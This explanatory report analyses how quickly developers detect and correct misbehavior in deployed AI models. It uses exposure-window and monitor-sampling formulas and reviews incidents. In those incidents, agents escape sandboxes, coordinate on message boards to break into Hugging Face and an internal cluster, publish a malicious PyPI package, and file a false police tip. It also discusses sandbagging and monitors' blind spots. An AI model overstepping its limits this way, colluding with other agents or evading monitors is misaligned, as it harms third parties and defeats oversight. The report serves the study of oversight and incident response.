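# How fast developers can detect and correct misbehavior in deployed AI models

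## What can be corrected in a deployed model, and how response time is measured

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, whether they are members of the public or the developer's own staff. Developers test models before deployment, but the tests miss some problems. For example, a chatbot may begin to flatter its users, or a coding assistant may delete files that nobody asked it to delete. The developer then has to notice the problem, decide that it deserves action, change something, and make sure the change reaches every user and works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that developers must be able to detect and correct problems after deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. How fast they can do this depends first on what they have to change.

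### The layers of a deployed product

The system users call "the model" has several parts. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Filters are separate classifiers that read the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. Tools and permissions determine whether the model can do things like browse the web, run code or write to a disk. User accounts control who gets access and how much.

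These parts change at different speeds. Closing an account or switching off a tool means changing a setting, which can take minutes. An engineer can edit a system prompt about as quickly. Developers can add a blocking rule to a filter at once, but training the filter to recognize a new kind of case takes longer. New weights usually take longest because they must be trained and then tested. A developer that has kept an earlier version can avoid this delay by restoring it, which is called a rollback. OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

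Microsoft's security blog describes a response built around these differences. In the first hour, responders try to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters and restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend the blocks to thousands of related items. Changes to classifiers and to the model itself come later. Responders keep monitoring after each stage because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a fix worked.

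A good deal can go wrong, and get fixed, without anyone touching the weights. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from the company that makes the Claude models, traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this after 34 days.
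- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing track of why it was doing things. The fix took 15 days.
- On April 16 it added a limit on the length of answers to the system prompt. It withdrew the limit after four days.

Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected. These were quality faults rather than misbehavior, but the same mechanics apply to both. They also show that changing a layer can be risky even when it is quick. Anthropic found no problem with the new length limit in several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set run afterwards showed a 3% drop.

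*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a team may have to restore in a rollback besides the old prompt: the configuration, the versions of connected tools, feature switches, request-routing rules, and memory in a format that the older version can read. Rollback cannot undo some effects, such as an email that an agent has already sent.

### Public products, internal use and open weights

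Reports of AI incidents often mix three settings, and a response time from one of them tells us rather little about the others.

Most public products use served models, which run on computers the developer controls and which users reach through an app or a programming interface. The developer can change any layer, but switching the model off stops customers' software that depends on it from working.

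Pausing a model is much less disruptive when it is used only inside the company. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI found it getting around its restrictions. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was working on, and then posted the results to a public GitHub page. OpenAI paused access, and no paying customer lost service.

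Developers also often run internal tests with fewer safeguards than their products have, which makes the tests look worse. Anthropic ran a set of cybersecurity tests in 2026 without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally adds before general release, and in some of them Claude models reached the real internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Slow detection in such a test does not show that detection would be as slow in a product with its monitors running, and a same-day halt to a test does not show that the company could halt a product with millions of users.

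Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a better version but cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded.

### Misbehavior and misuse

The fault may lie with the model or with the person using it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, in which outside actors abused Claude models. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files unasked, however, is misbehaving through no fault of the customer. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) separates the two in its list of incident types, with fraud and AI-assisted attacks under one heading and a model's own harmful or unexpected outputs under another.

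Misuse by a user and misbehavior by the model both need a response, but at different layers. Closing an account ends one fraudster's access but doesn't fix a model that deletes files for everybody, and retraining is a slow and expensive way to stop one fraudster. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, involve both problems. The user means harm and the safeguards fail, so the developer has reason to ban the user and repair the safeguards.

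### The clock

Detection time runs from the first misbehavior to the moment the developer recognizes it as a problem. (A complaint lying unread in a support queue does not count.) Decision time runs from recognition to the decision to act. Engineers then need time to apply the change, and the change needs time to reach everyone. Added together:

T = T(detect) + T(decide) + T(apply) + T(spread to all users)

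T is the exposure window, the period in which the misbehavior can do harm. It ends when the misbehavior is contained everywhere, which means only that further harm has stopped. Remediation, which means removing the cause and confirming that it is gone, may come much later.

A hypothetical case shows why the distinction between the terms matters. A company updates its coding assistant, and the new version sometimes deletes files outside the folder it is working in.

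| Step | Ends when | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | An engineer connects scattered complaints and reproduces the fault (day 26, 9:00) | 26 days |
| Decide | Managers agree to withdraw the permission to delete files (day 28, 9:00) | 2 days |
| Apply | Engineers change the setting (day 28, 10:00) | 1 hour |
| Spread | The last customer's software picks up the new setting (day 31, 10:00) | 3 days |

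The exposure window was 31 days and one hour, though the company can truthfully announce a one-hour fix. If the assistant wrongly deleted 200 files a day, it had deleted 5,200 by the time the engineer understood what was happening. It deleted another 400 while managers deliberated, about 8 during the fix, and roughly 300 while the change spread, if it spread at an even pace. Noticing the problem in half the time would have saved 2,600 files, compared with 8 for an instant fix. The cause is still in the weights, so customers will have an assistant that cannot delete anything until the company retrains the model.

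Detection can also take much longer than the other steps in real cases. The earliest incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests date to April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. Detection took between 84 and 113 days, depending on when in April the first incident occurred, while deciding on a correction and applying it took less than a day in total.

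The formula is a simplification. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, whereas Microsoft advises responders to contain first and investigate in parallel, so the terms overlap. It also assumes that the fix lasts. In early July 2026, OpenAI found that its test agents had abused an internal server for software packages. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe an improvised message board the agents had been using to share exploits. By July 8, the agents had found new routes to the internet and set up another board. The team had contained the problem without removing its cause, so the measurement of response time had to start again. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the same point about catastrophic cases, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Responders who relax containment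 before removing the threat have to start over.

### The 2023 framework

The idea that developers should plan all this in advance, as a discipline of its own, goes back largely to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They saw a good deal of work on testing models before release and very little public work on what to do afterwards. So they borrowed from computer security, and in particular from the incident-handling guide of NIST, the US standards institute, and proposed four stages:

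- Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who has authority to act, and agrees fallbacks with customers who cannot afford an outage.
- Monitoring and analysis: staff and automated systems gather signals, discard false alarms and pass serious cases upward.
- Execution: the developer judges how severe the incident is, contains it, and works on the cause.
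- Recovery and follow-up: the developer tests the repair, restores service, and finds out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

The 20 corrections in the list range from blocking a single user to shutting the model down. A developer can also limit access to approved users or cap the number of prompts per hour. It can restrict what the model does, for instance by filtering its outputs or limiting how far it can act on its own. It can also restrict what people do with the model, by forbidding high-stakes uses or cutting off tools. Shutdown can mean anything from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it. Only two of the 20 options involve retraining, and the rest work on the faster layers or shut the model down.

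O'Brien and his co-authors also asked which corrections should be automatic. Some failures happen too quickly for people to respond. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. But automatic triggers catch only problems that someone anticipated, so they also wanted manual triggers, and staff on duty with the authority to use them.

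In one hypothetical scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, the night team works out what is happening by 5 a.m., and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. The scenario is a good illustration of a plan working, but its timing is optimistic because the failure is so easy to notice. About 15% of requests get unrelated answers, and users complain at once. Misbehavior that is rare or looks plausible would not prompt such immediate complaints.

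The abstract limits the framework to cases where the developer, or someone else upstream, controls access to the model. The paper describes the restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models.

### What developers have taken up

Developers now use many of these corrective measures. The clearest example is limiting access to an approved list. Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and, according to iAfrica's *US government orders Anthropic to shut off access to Claude Fable 5*, shared it with roughly 50 vetted organizations instead of releasing it broadly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic releasing models to select partners first, and slowing or pausing some releases and training. Anthropic has also limited tools. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal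 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Correction can also be automatic, at least in test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to break out of a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This brings the exposure window close to zero for attempts the classifier recognizes, but does not shorten it for those it misses.

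OpenAI's handling of its long-running model comes closest to the full sequence of 2023. After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior. OpenAI judged the misses low in severity and restored limited access.

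Full shutdown of a major public model has also happened, though not in the way the framework described. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company shut down all access to both, according to American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, but kept its other models running. This shows that a developer can shut down individual models, but not whether it would do so unprompted, based on its own monitoring.

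Written guidance on monitoring and incident response has also grown. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and NIST's profile for generative AI both call for monitoring after release. CoSAI provides a sample chart of responsibilities in which an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for it, and lawyers advise. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists misalignment incidents, in which the model itself misbehaves, among those that existing response frameworks largely fail to cover. It finds no clear way to detect these incidents, trace their source or repair the damage, and calls for playbooks that responders have tested in practice.

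## How misbehavior is noticed, and how long that takes

A developer can learn that its model is misbehaving from user complaints, changes in usage figures, automated monitors that flag transcripts (records of what the model read, wrote and did), staff reviews of old transcripts, or reports from outsiders. Each channel works well for some faults and hardly at all for others, so detection time depends heavily on the kind of fault.

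### Complaints, ratings and usage figures

User complaints cover the whole product, cost the developer almost nothing to collect, and can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. But people complain about every model all the time. An engineer can't reproduce a fault from a message that the assistant "got dumber this week", and a few hundred extra messages like it are easy to mistake for the usual complaints.

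Anthropic went through this in the summer of 2025 and gave an unusually detailed account of it in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Three infrastructure faults had degraded Claude's answers at overlapping times:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went astray.
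- From August 25, a misconfiguration caused some servers to drop the odd Thai or Chinese character into English answers. Anthropic reversed it on September 2.
- Also from August 25, a change to the code that picks each next word set off a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. Anthropic began reversing that change on September 4.

Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 too, 30 days after the fault began. Complaints had arrived early in August, but the company could not tell them from normal variation until they became more frequent late in the month. Its regular tests showed no clear drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look inconsistent.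 When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

The model itself was not at fault here, but a misbehaving model would leave the same kind of evidence, and less of it if users don't mind the misbehavior. For example, early users tended to like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later rolled back. Ratings can improve as a fault like flattery gets worse.

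Usage figures, such as the share of answers that people rate badly or abandon, can reveal faults that users don't report, provided the faults are common. Suppose users rate a million answers a day and normally mark 5% as bad. By chance alone, that share varies by about 0.02 percentage points from day to day. A fault that affects 0.8% of answers, and raises bad ratings among those from 5% to 15%, raises the overall share by 0.08 points. A careful analyst could detect that increase, unless changes around weekends and holidays hide it. A fault in one answer per million, even one as serious as deleting a user's files, raises the share by at most 0.0001 points, which is far too little to detect.

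### Searching for unhappy users

Some users who run into a fault never report it, but they do become curt, confused or upset as the conversation goes on. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used these changes in mood to look for faults that nobody had identified yet. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. Finally, they group the cases to find common themes.

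Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and gave delivery times for work it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A test written in advance might easily have missed either fault. The macro, for example, looked fine until somebody ran it.

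Sheahan also checked the method against known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Working only from conversations, the judges identified differences such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This is a reasonable check, though recovering known differences is easier than finding unknown ones. On a separate test set, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, and o3 was better than o1, mainly because the newer models missed fewer real cases. But problem behavior was more common in the test set than in real traffic, so the results are a poor guide to how many false alarms staff would have to read in practice.

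The method depends on someone in the conversation being unhappy, so it would mostly miss flattery and would catch harm to third parties only by luck. In one example, ChatGPT polished a plea for a gift card that looked like part of a romance scam. The judges flagged the conversation because the messages the user wanted rewritten sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". When an agent works alone overnight, there is no user to react to its misbehavior until morning.

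### How long a sampling monitor takes

Monitors don't need an unhappy user. They are automated reviewers, often language models themselves, that read transcripts and flag suspect ones for people to examine. Having them read everything is expensive, so developers often check only a sample. The expected wait for a first true flag then depends on four numbers:

- N, the number of interactions a day
- p, the fault rate, meaning the share of interactions in which the model misbehaves
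- s, the share of interactions that the monitor reads
- r, the monitor's recall, meaning the share of real cases it flags among those it reads

The model produces N·p faulty interactions a day. About N·p·s of these fall into the sample, and the monitor flags N·p·s·r of them. If faults occur independently and at a steady rate, the average wait in days is the inverse of that number:

average wait = 1 / (N·p·s·r)

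The probability of having no true flag after t days is e^(−N·p·s·r·t). This falls to 5% when t = ln(20)/(N·p·s·r), so a developer that wants to be 95% sure of getting a true flag must allow about three times the average wait.

If a model handles 100 million interactions a day and misbehaves in one of every million, it misbehaves 100 times a day. A 1% sample contains an average of one of those cases a day, and a monitor with 50% recall flags half of the cases in the sample. The first flag takes two days on average. It takes six days to reach a 95% chance of at least one flag, and by then the model has misbehaved about 600 times.

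False alarms can make the wait much longer. The monitor checks a million interactions a day, nearly all of them harmless. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of those, staff receive about 1,000 false flags a day and one true flag every two days. At five minutes a flag, reading them all takes 83 hours a day, or full-time work for about ten people. If the company can afford only one person, who can read about a tenth of the flags, the average wait for somebody to read a true flag grows from two days to about twenty.

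The table varies one or two of the numbers at a time, and keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1%.

| Situation | True flags per day | Average wait | Wait for 95% confidence | False flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 2 days | 6 days | 1,000 |
| Recall rises to 90% | 0.9 | 27 hours | 3.3 days | 1,000 |
| The monitor reads everything | 50 | 29 minutes | 86 minutes | 100,000 |
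| The fault is 100 times rarer | 0.005 | 200 days | 20 months | 1,000 |
| Internal tool with 100,000 interactions a day, all read | 0.05 | 20 days | 60 days | 100 |

Reading everything shortens the wait a hundredfold but also produces a hundred times as many false flags. Reading everything helps only if the false-alarm rate also falls, or if a second, more careful monitor screens the flags before people read them. Small deployments can be slow to reveal a rare fault. In the last row, the model misbehaves so seldom that finding the first case takes weeks even with complete coverage.

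A fault rate of one in a million is plausible. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), the company's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%, or fewer than two per million. These rates cover only detected cases, so the true rates could be higher.

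A developer could use sentiment to choose which conversations the monitor reads. If faults are twice as common in unhappy conversations as in conversations overall, sampling only the unhappy ones doubles p within the sample and halves the wait for the same amount of reading. This helps, but much less than good recall or a low false-alarm rate.

The formula leaves out several complications. Engineers may need to see more than one flagged case before they recognize a pattern. If they need five similar cases, the average wait in the example is ten days instead of two. Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed flags about faulty training environments (the practice tasks on which it trains models), which kept some of them in use longer. Most importantly, r varies with the kind of misbehavior. If the monitor doesn't recognize a particular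 kind, r is zero and the wait is infinite, however much traffic the product has.

### Monitors that block an action before it runs

A monitor that checks transcripts afterwards can limit the harm but cannot prevent the first case of misbehavior. A blocking monitor, such as the classifier Anthropic added to its test environments in August 2026, can prevent it. Anthropic acknowledged that before then it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts.

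Anthropic later tested several monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests:

- The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior.
- The classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5, which stop customers from using it for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents.
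- The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks the actions that a coding assistant proposes while working unsupervised, would have stopped two of the three.
- A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have flagged two, but probably not the most serious one.

These results are encouraging, with some reservations. Anthropic built the new blocking monitors after the incidents and with this type of failure in mind, so they should catch it. A better test would use misbehavior that the monitors' designers had not seen. The Fable 5 classifiers flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in every transcript, but Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much there. Models in those tests are told to attack something, so a monitor that blocked every attack would prevent the test from running.

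False alarms also do more harm when they interrupt work. Suppose a blocking monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in a thousand, and a coding assistant takes 1,000 actions during a long task. If the errors are independent, the task has a 63% chance of being wrongly interrupted at least once. The auto-mode classifier limits the disruption by refusing only the flagged action and letting the assistant try something else. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row. A developer that ends the task at the first flag, as Anthropic does in its test environments, needs a much lower false-alarm rate or much more tolerance for tasks ended by mistake.

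The test runs in which Claude broke into outside systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that lagged by an hour could still have stopped much of the activity. But in one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in that time, so a one-hour lag would have been too long to prevent those installations.

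### Going back through old transcripts

Anthropic had no monitor that caught these incidents when they happened. It began looking for such incidents because OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing transcripts on July 23, had identified three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organizations they could reach on July 27. The company published its account on July 30.

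Evidence of the earliest break-in had been available since April, and finding it took two days once somebody looked. Most of the delay came from nobody looking, so an earlier search could have shortened it even without a better monitor.

The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access, but the automated search that staff had used to find such runs missed some. Staff came across the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Those runs included another break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. It had gone unnoticed for between six and eight months.

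Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that this case shows how expensive it can be to find out. Few developers could afford a search on that scale. A duty to report without a duty to look also favors companies that don't look, which seems backwards to me.

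A search also finds only the kinds of misbehavior it is designed to find. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted an invented sighting through the page's tip form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places this in a group of less serious incidents, in which models submitted forms they should have left alone or worked around limits on data and web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

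According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company notified the police nine days later, on October 7, and published its report on October 9. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable". The delay did little damage this time because the tip had ended up in spam and never reached a homicide investigator, but a more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate someone. The police had not noticed anything themselves, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

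### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders can see effects that do not appear in a developer's own records or that the developer has not published. Outsiders found the posts that OpenAI's agents left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the first successful post to May 24, 2026. The agents went on to write roughly 17,000 posts, almost 600 a day, under more than 3,700 names. They used the wiki to pass each other answers and links during timed research tasks.

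A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. On June 21, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site the way a person would, and the posting stopped the next day. This suggests that OpenAI knew by June 21, four weeks after the first post, but the date it found out is not public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their reconstruction of the episode on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed it. OpenAI had treated it as misalignment research, to be covered in research publications, rather than as a security incident.

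The cases so far give very different delays, depending on whether the clock stops when the developer knew or when the public did:

| Case | Began | Developer knew | Public account | Time to knowledge | Knowledge to public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | August 5, 2025 | Late August 2025 | September 17, 2025 | About 3 weeks or more | About 3 weeks |
| First three break-ins by Claude | From April 2026 | July 23–24, 2026 | July 30, 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | About a week |
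| Fourth break-in by Claude | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 6 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | 72 days | 11 days |
| Wiki posts by OpenAI's agents | May 24, 2026 | Probably by June 21, 2026 | September 4, 2026, by outsiders | Probably 4 weeks or less | About 11 weeks |

OpenAI probably noticed the wiki posts sooner than Anthropic noticed the break-ins or the tip, and then took much longer to tell anybody. Publication dates alone don't show this. The table is also a biased sample, since it contains only cases that somebody found and published. It leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, which have longer detection times than any of these.

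Victims can't be relied on to report misbehavior either. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the break-in. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Claude's malicious package in under an hour, but they handled it like any other malware. Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review. An outsider can therefore contain the harm without the developer learning that its model caused it.

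Even an outsider who recognizes a fault may not know where to send it. About 98.5% of the wiki edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which many companies rent, and anybody can choose a user name like "OpenAIResearcher". Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), propose a disclosure channel for AI flaws modeled on the one for software vulnerabilities. It has three parts:

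- Reporters would use a standard form, so that the developer can reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. Researchers would also follow agreed rules on how to test.
- Developers would run disclosure programs that accept a broad range of flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.
- Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it concerns, because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models and the products built on them.

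The first part would do the most to shorten detection time, because it turns a vague complaint into something an engineer can check. The proposal would help less with rare, random misbehavior, which an outsider may see once and never reproduce. It also would not require developers to tell the public anything. SiliconANGLE reports that, in OpenAI's view, the industry has no standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use, and that the company promised in September to publish a framework.

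### Whether detection is improving

Detection has probably improved a lot for misbehavior that consists of a recognizable act. In early 2026, a Claude model could break into an outside system during a test and remain undiscovered for months. After August, the new classifier would probably block the same attempt. Anthropic now also monitors transcripts from nearly all internal use of agents. If better models make better judges, as Sheahan found, some of the improvement should come with little extra effort.

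But Anthropic concedes that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior this serious, and its monitor for finished transcripts would probably have missed the worst of the three break-ins. Newer models still need monitoring. In a simulation of that break-in, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The simulation was designed to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

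Misbehavior that involves no recognizable act would be harder to catch than a break-in. Suppose a model held back on one kind of task, completing 50% of those tasks when it could have completed 60%. Models often fail at difficult tasks, and a deliberate failure looks much like an honest one, so no single transcript might contain anything worth flagging. Someone would first have to suspect a difference, then compare success rates across two groups of transcripts. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60% requires about 385 independent tasks in each group.

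Tests before release may also become less informative. Anthropic warns that models may come to recognize evaluations and behave better during them. If a model usually suspects it is being tested, its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and developers have to rely more on what they can detect after deployment. Anthropic also expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

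The improvement is greatest for kinds of misbehavior that developers have already seen. Anthropic's precautions are consistent with this. Even with the blocking classifier in place, the company is keeping live internet access off in its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

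## From a warning to a decision to act

After a monitor flags a problem or someone complains, a person still has to check whether the problem is real, judge how serious it is, and get the case to someone who can order a stop. Real-time blocking skips these steps, but only for behavior that the blocking monitor detects. For everything else, the exposure window includes the time people take to decide, which was weeks in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

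### Triage, severity and escalation

In triage, the first sorting of flags, the person on duty discards obvious false alarms and gives each remaining case a severity level, which determines the response. A minor case can wait until the next working day, while a serious one sets off a page, an alert that reaches staff at any hour. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority.

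Software companies have done this for decades, but Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* gives several reasons why it is harder with AI:

- Security teams usually classify incidents by whether somebody stole data, altered it or made it unavailable. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions fits none of these categories, so the case lands in a generic one and loses its urgency.
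- Severity depends on context. A wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than a wrong answer about a film.
- There may be no single defect to find. Training data, later fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own messages can combine to produce the behavior.
- Ordinary security logs don't record strange changes in a model's outputs, and privacy settings limit what investigators can read.

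Responders who wait until they understand the cause may wait a long time. Microsoft's test of readiness is whether responders can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whatever the cause. But the 60 minutes start only when somebody declares an incident, which may never happen.

### Whether to pause before investigating

Suppose a flag is genuine with probability p, and a genuine case does h dollars of harm an hour. If responders let the model run while they investigate, they accept an expected harm of p·h an hour. If they pause it, they lose c dollars an hour whether or not the flag is genuine. Pausing first is cheaper when

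p·h > c, or p > c/h

The length of the investigation cancels out. Responders who are very unsure should still pause if the possible harm is large enough compared with the losses from pausing. The figures below are invented and assume that each pause would stop all of the harm.

| What responders would pause | Cost of the pause per hour | Harm per hour if genuine | Pause first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
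| An internal test | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2% |
| One tool in a public product | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10% |
| The whole public product | $1 million | $100,000 | Never, on these figures |

A developer that can switch off a single tool can act on much weaker evidence than one whose only option is to withdraw the product.

False alarms slow the decision because they lower p. In the earlier example of a sampling monitor, about one flag in 2,000 (0.05%) was genuine, which is too low to justify a pause. If a second check keeps 90% of the true flags and discards 99% of the false ones, the chance that a remaining flag is genuine rises to about 4%. That is enough to justify pausing the internal test but not the public tool.

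The formula leaves out the cost of restarting a long run and treats all harm as if money could compensate for it. It also assumes that the person deciding weighs the pause fairly against the harm. In practice, the developer pays for the pause, while other people may suffer most of the harm. The cost of the pause is also certain and immediate, while the harm may never happen.

There is some evidence of commercial pressure at OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned top executives about security during model tests, months before the Hugging Face incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that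 some staff had criticized the company's security practices internally even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. The emails concern how OpenAI prepared its tests, and they don't prove that a release date influenced any later decision to let a test continue.

### The Hugging Face incident

The incident happened in internal testing. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, mainly, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of actions that its products have. Many copies of the models worked as agents, each on its own task. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without the internet,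 but it let them install software packages from an internal server. The agents used that server to post messages to each other and then to get out of the test environment.

The timeline comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. Its times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | In a training run, an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | No known reaction |
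| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator rights over the server | No known reaction |
| June 27 | Agents scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
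| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity knocked out the server | Responders opened a security incident on July 5, took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known reaction |
| July 10 | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them | No known reaction |
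| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers | No known reaction |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
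| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

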